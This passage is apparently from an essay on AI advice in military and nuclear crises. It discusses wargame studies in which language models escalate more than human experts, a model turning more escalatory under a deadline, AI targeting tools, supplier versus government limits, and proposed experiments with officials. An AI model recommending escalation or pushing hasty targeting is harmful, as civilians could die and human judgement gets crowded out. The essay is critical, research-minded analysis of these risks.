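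The most relevant comparison with humans is a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, who gave national security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen and colleagues say more cautiously that the models' responses "can be more aggressive", and note that the game had no nuclear options. The models tested in the study are now old.

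Payne compares his results with history, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. The comparison is unfair because real leaders, unlike players in a game, know that real people will die. He points out that the historical record is short and that luck may have played a part in it. A fair test would have people play his game under the same rules, including the rule that rewards escalation.

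Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how people would behave in a crisis. They also offer a plausible reason why models escalate. Much of the published writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. If this is right, a model's advice may reflect what states want their enemies to believe.

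Safety training seems to make models less likely to escalate. Payne suggests that it made GPT-5.2 less likely to escalate until the model faced a deadline, and in Rivera's study, the version of GPT-4 without such training escalated the most. Neither result proves that safety training caused the difference, because outsiders can't see how OpenAI trained its models.

### Advice on targets

Armed forces use AI far more often for conventional operations than for nuclear questions. A targeting tool may search images for vehicles, match them with intercepted calls, rank possible targets and suggest a weapon. Fujimoto and Benz report that defence contractors have built systems that propose "kill-chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. They add that the US strategy for linking its forces' data also covers nuclear command and communications, so a tool first used for conventional targeting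 may not stay entirely separate from nuclear decisions.

In March 2026 The Washington Post reported that Anthropic's model Claude was central to the US campaign in Iran. "Central" could mean anything from summarising intelligence to proposing targets. Proposing targets needs stricter limits, because a mistake may kill civilians rather than waste an analyst's time.

The laws of war require commanders to distinguish fighters from civilians and not to attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that these duties belong to people, who can't hand them over to a machine. It accepts AI to support human judgement, but not to replace it. This is close to the second position, which allows advice when a responsible person decides. But deciding whether harm is excessive also takes a moral judgement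 that no estimate of casualties can settle.

Speed is the main threat to that judgement. Suppose a team has eight hours a day to review ten proposed targets, or 48 minutes for each. If a new tool proposes 100 targets and commanders expect a decision on all of them, the team has less than five minutes for each. A person would still approve every strike, but would be much less likely to notice that a building marked as a barracks had become a school. A limit on the number of targets per reviewer might therefore protect civilians better than another rule requiring human approval.

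### Who may set the limits

Anthropic and the US defence department disagreed over the company's restrictions on using Claude for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute raised the question of whether a supplier may restrict how a government uses its model. Neither restriction covers advice, so even if the department had accepted both, Claude could still have recommended a target to an officer who then approved it.

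Suppliers have some claim to set limits, because they know their models' weaknesses better than most customers do and nobody should have to sell a product for a use they consider unsafe. But voters can't remove a company's directors, and the company's limits apply only to its own products, so a department that dislikes those limits can buy from a less strict rival. The CIA's Michael Ellis reasonably objected to depending on one company's whims.

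A defence department answers to elected leaders, which gives its rules more legitimacy. But it also wants to use the tools, and a new administration can change its rules quickly, as happened to the US framework of 2024. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US advocacy group, argues that the law should set the limits, not the Pentagon or Silicon Valley alone. This seems right for deciding which uses are acceptable. A legislature could also require suppliers to disclose how often a model changes its recommendation when someone repeats the question. Buyers need this information whatever the rules on use are.

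The group's first proposed safeguard is to preserve human-in-the-loop requirements. On its own, that would leave the same gap as the nuclear pledges.

### Experiments that could settle the question

An inexpensive first step would be to give the benchmark's 76 escalation scenarios to serving officers and diplomats, and to let both people and models answer in their own words. This would show whether models recommend nuclear threats more often than the people who now advise leaders, how often experts disagree with each other, and how often they change their answers when asked again a month later.

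The more important experiment would measure how advice affects people. Teams of officials would play the same crisis with the same amount of time. Researchers would randomly give some teams an AI adviser that recommends actions, others an AI that only answers factual questions, and the rest human staff alone. Each player would record a view before seeing any advice. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a series of randomised crisis games with human players from early 2023, so such games are feasible. Varying what players knew about a rival's AI had no observable effect on strategy in those games, but they didn't test AI advice.

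The designers can include facts that have a right answer, since people will disagree about whether a threat was wise. A warning of an incoming attack would be real in half the games and a false alarm in the other half. Researchers could then count how many teams retaliated after a false alarm and how many ignored a real attack. They should also vary the deadline, because GPT-5.2's behaviour changed so much under one.

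If 10% of teams without AI fell for the false alarm, detecting a rise to 20% with AI would take about 200 teams in each group that faced a false alarm. Few governments could spare that many senior officials, so most players would have to be junior officers or students, with a smaller group of senior officials to check whether they behave differently.

If teams with AI recommendations made more of these mistakes than teams with human staff, and instructions to consider de-escalation didn't fix the problem, the case for banning AI recommendations in a crisis would be strong. If teams whose AI only answered factual questions also did worse, the ban would have to cover summaries and searches too. If AI helped teams recognise false alarms without making them miss real attacks, a complete ban would be hard to defend, because a team without AI might start a war over a false alarm.

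The answer would apply only to the models and instructions in the trial, and it might not hold in a real crisis, when a president may be more frightened than any player. People who accept the irreversibility argument because AI advice has no tested record could change their minds after enough good results, but those who believe that a person must make this choice unaided, however good the advice, would have no reason to.
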